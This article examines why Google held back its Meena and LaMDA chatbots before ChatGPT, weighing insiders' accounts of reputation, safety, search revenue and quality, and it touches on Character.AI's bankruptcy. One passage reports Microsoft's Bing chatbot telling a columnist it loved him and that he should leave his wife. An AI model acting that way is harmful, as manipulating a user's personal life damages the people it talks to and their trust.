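Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and the court filing also mentioned the high cost of developing the business. On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of its app and AI models. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful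 Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and still needs the court's approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The News International reported that the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators.

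The founders had left long before the bankruptcy. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers, and licensed Character.AI's technology. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, gives the reported price as $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, the model family that had by then replaced LaMDA in Google's chatbot. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began, and added, "Only took 10 years," as quoted by Moyo (2026) in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*.

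## Why did Google hold back, and does it now call that a mistake?

In January 2020, Google said it was withholding Meena because of concerns about safety and bias. People who worked on Google's chatbots have since added other reasons: the company feared for its reputation, it wanted to protect search advertising, and the product wasn't good enough yet. Nearly all of them spoke after ChatGPT had made holding back look harmful to Google, and most were talking about LaMDA, Meena's successor.

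| Speaker | Date | Chatbot | Reason given | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | December 2022 | LaMDA | Reputation, invented answers | Head of Google's AI division |
| Google spokesman | March 2023 | Meena and LaMDA | A prototype, not a safe and reliable product | Google |
| Noam Shazeer | April and September 2023 | LaMDA | Risk to the brand | Head of Character.AI |
| Jeff Dean | Early 2025 | Meena | Errors, offensive replies | Google's chief scientist |
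| Mustafa Suleyman | 2025 | LaMDA | Safety, errors, the search business | Head of Microsoft's AI division |
| Sundar Pichai | October 2025, April 2026 | LaMDA | Quality, toxic replies | Google's chief executive |
| Sergey Brin | December 2025 | Chatbots in general | Fear of "dumb" replies | Google co-founder and board member |
| Thibault Sottiaux | August 2026 | LMChat | Competition with search | OpenAI engineer |

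Each of them had something to gain from their own account. Google's leaders look better if the company was careful rather than timid. Shazeer was promoting a startup whose advantage was speed, and Suleyman and Sottiaux had gone to work for Google's rivals. So it helps to compare their accounts with what Google did.

### Concern for users

A company whose main worry was harm to users would test for that harm, decide how much it could accept, and release the chatbot once it passed. Google did some of this. By January 2022, it had developed methods that more than halved LaMDA's rate of unsafe replies. PPC Land quotes Pichai as saying on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in April 2026 that the LaMDA he had seen inside Google was "a lot more toxic", apparently compared with the version in the AI Test Kitchen app.

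Nemade's account also supports this explanation. He worked on the team that wanted to release Meena, yet he reported that Google's leaders refused because of safety and fairness concerns. He had no obvious reason to make their motives sound better than they were, though he could only repeat the reason they gave.

Concern for users doesn't fully explain why Google held Meena back. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to it, and executives refused, even though researchers looking for offensive replies would have been in little danger from them.

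### Fear for Google's reputation

At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that he and Pichai worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less.

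Shazeer gave much the same explanation from outside the company. When the hosts of No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) asked why Google hadn't released LaMDA, he guessed that the reason was how much a large company risks compared with how much it stands to gain. Five months later, in Shazeer and Wang (2023), *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, he sounded more certain, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". But he had not made the decision himself, so his earlier "I would guess" probably describes what he knew more accurately.

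Size can't be the whole reason either, because Microsoft, also a very large company, put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023 despite its humiliation over Tay. Microsoft had far less to lose in search than Google, whose main product depended on people trusting its results.

Fear of embarrassment explains several of Google's choices that concern for users does not. It gave Google a reason to keep out outside researchers, who could embarrass it with one screenshot, to show prepared conversations, and to limit one of its first public demos to the topic of dogs. It also explains why Google could relax once another company had made chatbot mistakes familiar. Pichai came close to saying this at a conference in October 2025. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said that LaMDA had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", and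 that when ChatGPT launched he knew "the window had shifted".

Fox Business reported that, according to current and former employees, years of controversy had made executives wary. Some of that controversy came too late to affect the Meena decision. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, left in late 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, which Google denied. Lemoine's claims about LaMDA came in 2022. These episodes may help explain why Google kept refusing, but in January 2020 its executives could only have had earlier ones in mind, such as Tay and the protests over Project Maven.

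Bard's mistake about the James Webb telescope suggests the fear was reasonable. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% in a day, according to Bouchard (2026). Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's new Bing, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

Of the four explanations, reputation best fits how Google behaved between 2020 and 2023. It is hard to separate from safety, though, because a racist reply would have both hurt the user and embarrassed Google.

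### Protecting search advertising

The employees who spoke to Fox Business said executives also feared a chatbot would hurt search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Someone who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements. In February 2023, Fortune explained that Microsoft was in a different position because it sells workplace software, which a chatbot could improve. Google also had to consider news publishers, who already had disputes with the company and would lose visitors if it summarised their articles.

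Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who worked at Google before joining Microsoft, remembered colleagues making this argument about LaMDA. Probably half of those who tried it were "brutal skeptics", he said in remarks quoted by Windows Central. They expected it to remain unsafe, to keep inventing facts and to "undermine our search business". The other half thought it might be the future of search. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said, according to ITPro. If he is right, the same people objected on both commercial and safety grounds, and it may be impossible to say which objection decided the matter.

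Fear of losing advertising revenue explains Google's caution about LaMDA better than its caution about Meena. Meena could not look anything up, and its published conversations were mostly small talk, so few people would have used it instead of a search engine. De Freitas and Shazeer did tell colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise search. But this fear would not have been a reason to deny access to a small group of researchers, who could not have visibly affected Google's revenue.

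Google was still exploring uses for the technology. From early 2022, it internally demonstrated search products that included AI-written answers, according to Elizabeth Reid, then its vice president of search.

Pichai told the Wall Street Journal in April 2023 that chatbots did not threaten search and that the opportunity was "bigger than before". Fortune (2023) doubted this because Google already had 93% of the search market and so had little left to gain. That is a good argument that Google had a motive to hold back, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on that motive in 2020.

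### A product that wasn't good enough

According to Fox Business, a Google spokesman said in March 2023 that a research prototype is a long way from a dependable product that people can safely use every day. That is true of most prototypes, but it doesn't explain why Google refused a research demo, since a demo is a way to show people a prototype.

Dean was more specific at the staff meeting in December 2022, where he complained that chatbots "can make stuff up" and gave the example of one telling you that elephants lay the largest eggs, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022). He gave a fuller account in early 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. This is the most useful testimony about quality because Dean mentioned Meena by name.

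Dean said that Google employees stuck at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. But the company looked at chatbots "from a search perspective". A search engine should ideally be right every time, and these models were nowhere near that. They might also say offensive things, which Google wanted to work on before releasing one. Dean then admitted that Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful chatbots could be for things people would never ask a search engine to do, such as summarising a text or drafting a note to the vet.

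People have since shortened Dean's account to the claim that Google found its chatbot no better than search. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) kept closer to what he said, reporting both the errors and the safety problems. The short version leaves out his point that Google was judging the chatbot by the wrong standard.

Others at Google came to the same view. Jack Krawczyk, who led the work on Bard, told employees in early 2023 that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", and asked why search should be their first big application. Shazeer had already built a company on this idea. He told Wang that a chatbot that acts as a doctor has to avoid false information, but that making things up is "a feature" of one that acts as a friend, because it is entertainment.

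Pichai says LaMDA was nearly ready. He said in October 2025 that, without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* reports a more technical reason from 2026, which is that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's replies, and further training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer.

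Dean gave this some support in December 2022, when he told staff that Google was "absolutely looking" to put such models into real products. But nobody can know what Google would have done without ChatGPT, and Google launched Bard knowing that it was imperfect. Meena's lack of quality was probably a good reason to keep it out of Google Assistant, but it was a weaker reason to refuse a demo, which Google could have labelled as an experiment, as it later did with Bard.

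### Sottiaux and LMChat

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote about a different Google chatbot, LMChat, in posts on X at the start of August 2026. It came from DeepMind, an AI lab Google had bought in 2014, which still worked separately from Meena's creators. Sottiaux said LMChat was much like ChatGPT but a year earlier, which would put it in late 2021. He had been on the LMChat team, according to Jay (2026) in *赛博义父Tibo爆料*.

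Sottiaux said Google was too nervous to release LMChat. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) reports that the company worried about competition with its own search engine. Sottiaux also said Google did not let DeepMind launch products that might disrupt Google's existing business. If such a rule existed, it would be the strongest evidence that Google was protecting search, because it would have applied no matter how safe or accurate the chatbot was. Others who worked at DeepMind could presumably confirm or deny it.

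The only evidence for the rule so far is Jay's memory of events almost five years earlier, and he now works for Google's main rival. He describes his job at DeepMind as building tools for researchers, so he may have heard about the decision second-hand.

Sottiaux, replying to a summary of Dean's story about an internal chatbot, said the chatbot was LMChat. But Dean had named Meena in his interview with Patel. The two men seem to have been describing different chatbots, built by different teams about two years apart. Sottiaux's account may show how Google treated DeepMind's products by late 2021, but it can't explain why Google withheld Meena in January 2020.

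### What Google's leaders have conceded

Brin has come closest to calling Google's caution a mistake. At Stanford University in December 2025, he said that Google "for sure messed up", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He said the company had not taken the transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017, had invested too little in computing power, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

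Brin did not mention Meena. "Dumb things" could mean offensive, false or merely embarrassing replies, so it's unclear from his remark which of these Google feared. He had stepped down as president of Alphabet in December 2019, a month before Google announced Meena, and may not have taken part in the decision. He also doesn't believe that Google should always launch sooner. In the same talk, he said he regretted selling Google Glass, the company's smart glasses, before they were cheap and polished enough, and he advised students to develop their ideas for longer.

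Dean was less critical. He told Patel that Google's path was "not a bad path to have taken", then added, "Would we like to have released the chatbot earlier? Maybe." He most clearly regretted misjudging what people would use chatbots for.

Pichai has conceded the least. In June 2023 he said that in some areas Google had "chosen not to be the first to put a product out" (PYMNTS). In 2025 he credited OpenAI for going first but argued that releasing LaMDA at that time would have carried "a lot of risk". Current and former employees have blamed his cautious, consensus-driven style for Google losing its lead. He told Bloomberg that the reality was "quite different" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) and that building consensus makes a decision more effective.

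Only a second-hand account is available of the view of Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026. Jay paraphrases a biography in which Hassabis says that many people had recognised the power of large language models, and that Sam Altman was simply bold enough to release one without considering safety. In this account, Hassabis criticises OpenAI but expresses no regret about Google. He has since become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026).

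### Was the caution a mistake?

Holding Meena back looks like a business mistake. Google lost its lead and the two people most eager to build the product, whom it later brought back at great expense. It also learned late what people wanted from chatbots, which a small public test might have shown it in 2020. But the damage wasn't permanent. By April 2026 Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had 650 million monthly users, according to Bouchard.

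Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the best argument that Google's caution wasn't a mistake for the public. Soon after Microsoft opened a preview in February 2023, users reported wrong answers and disturbing conversations. In one, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited the length of chats to make aggressive or creepy replies less likely. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, rootnodes found it "a little chilling" that financial pressure could push companies to release powerful technology so early.

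Google had good reason to think a public launch of Meena would go wrong. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used a far more capable model, and the company had Tay to learn from, yet it still had to change the chatbot within weeks because of how it behaved.

But Microsoft also learned about the problem because outsiders were using the chatbot, and it could respond because it controlled access. Long, strange conversations are hard to anticipate, so it helps to have people deliberately look for them. The Bing case therefore supports Google's refusal to launch a product much better than it supports refusing a small, supervised test.

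### Can one company's restraint achieve anything?

A common argument against holding back is that it only lets a less careful company take the lead. If several companies can build the same thing, the public gets it anyway, and the cautious company loses its influence over how people use it. Hassabis's complaint about Altman describes roughly this outcome, though he seems to have meant it as a defence of Google.

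Google's restraint was especially easy to get around because it withheld the chatbot but published its methods in the papers on the transformer and Meena. Researchers could also leave and take their experience with them, as De Freitas and Shazeer did when they went to Character.AI. Brin noted that others, such as Ilya Sutskever, had moved from Google to OpenAI. Shazeer told Patel that Google now publishes "a little less" of what it does, and Dean said it might keep private the techniques it considers critical.

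The usual reply is that a delay is still worthwhile because safety research takes time. Google did use some of the delay to make LaMDA safer while the public had no access to it. A company can also do such work after a release, as Facebook did with Blender, but people are then using the less safe version in the meantime.

A release can also push competitors to move faster. Google hurried to launch Bard in response to ChatGPT. If Google had released a hit chatbot in 2021, its rivals might have hurried too, and the whole industry would have had less time to prepare.

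This is a stronger argument for withholding LaMDA than for withholding Meena. Facebook released Blender publicly within three months of the Meena announcement, and that did not set off a race. A public Meena would probably have drawn more attention than Blender because of Google's name, but keeping it private is unlikely to have delayed the rush of 2023 by much.
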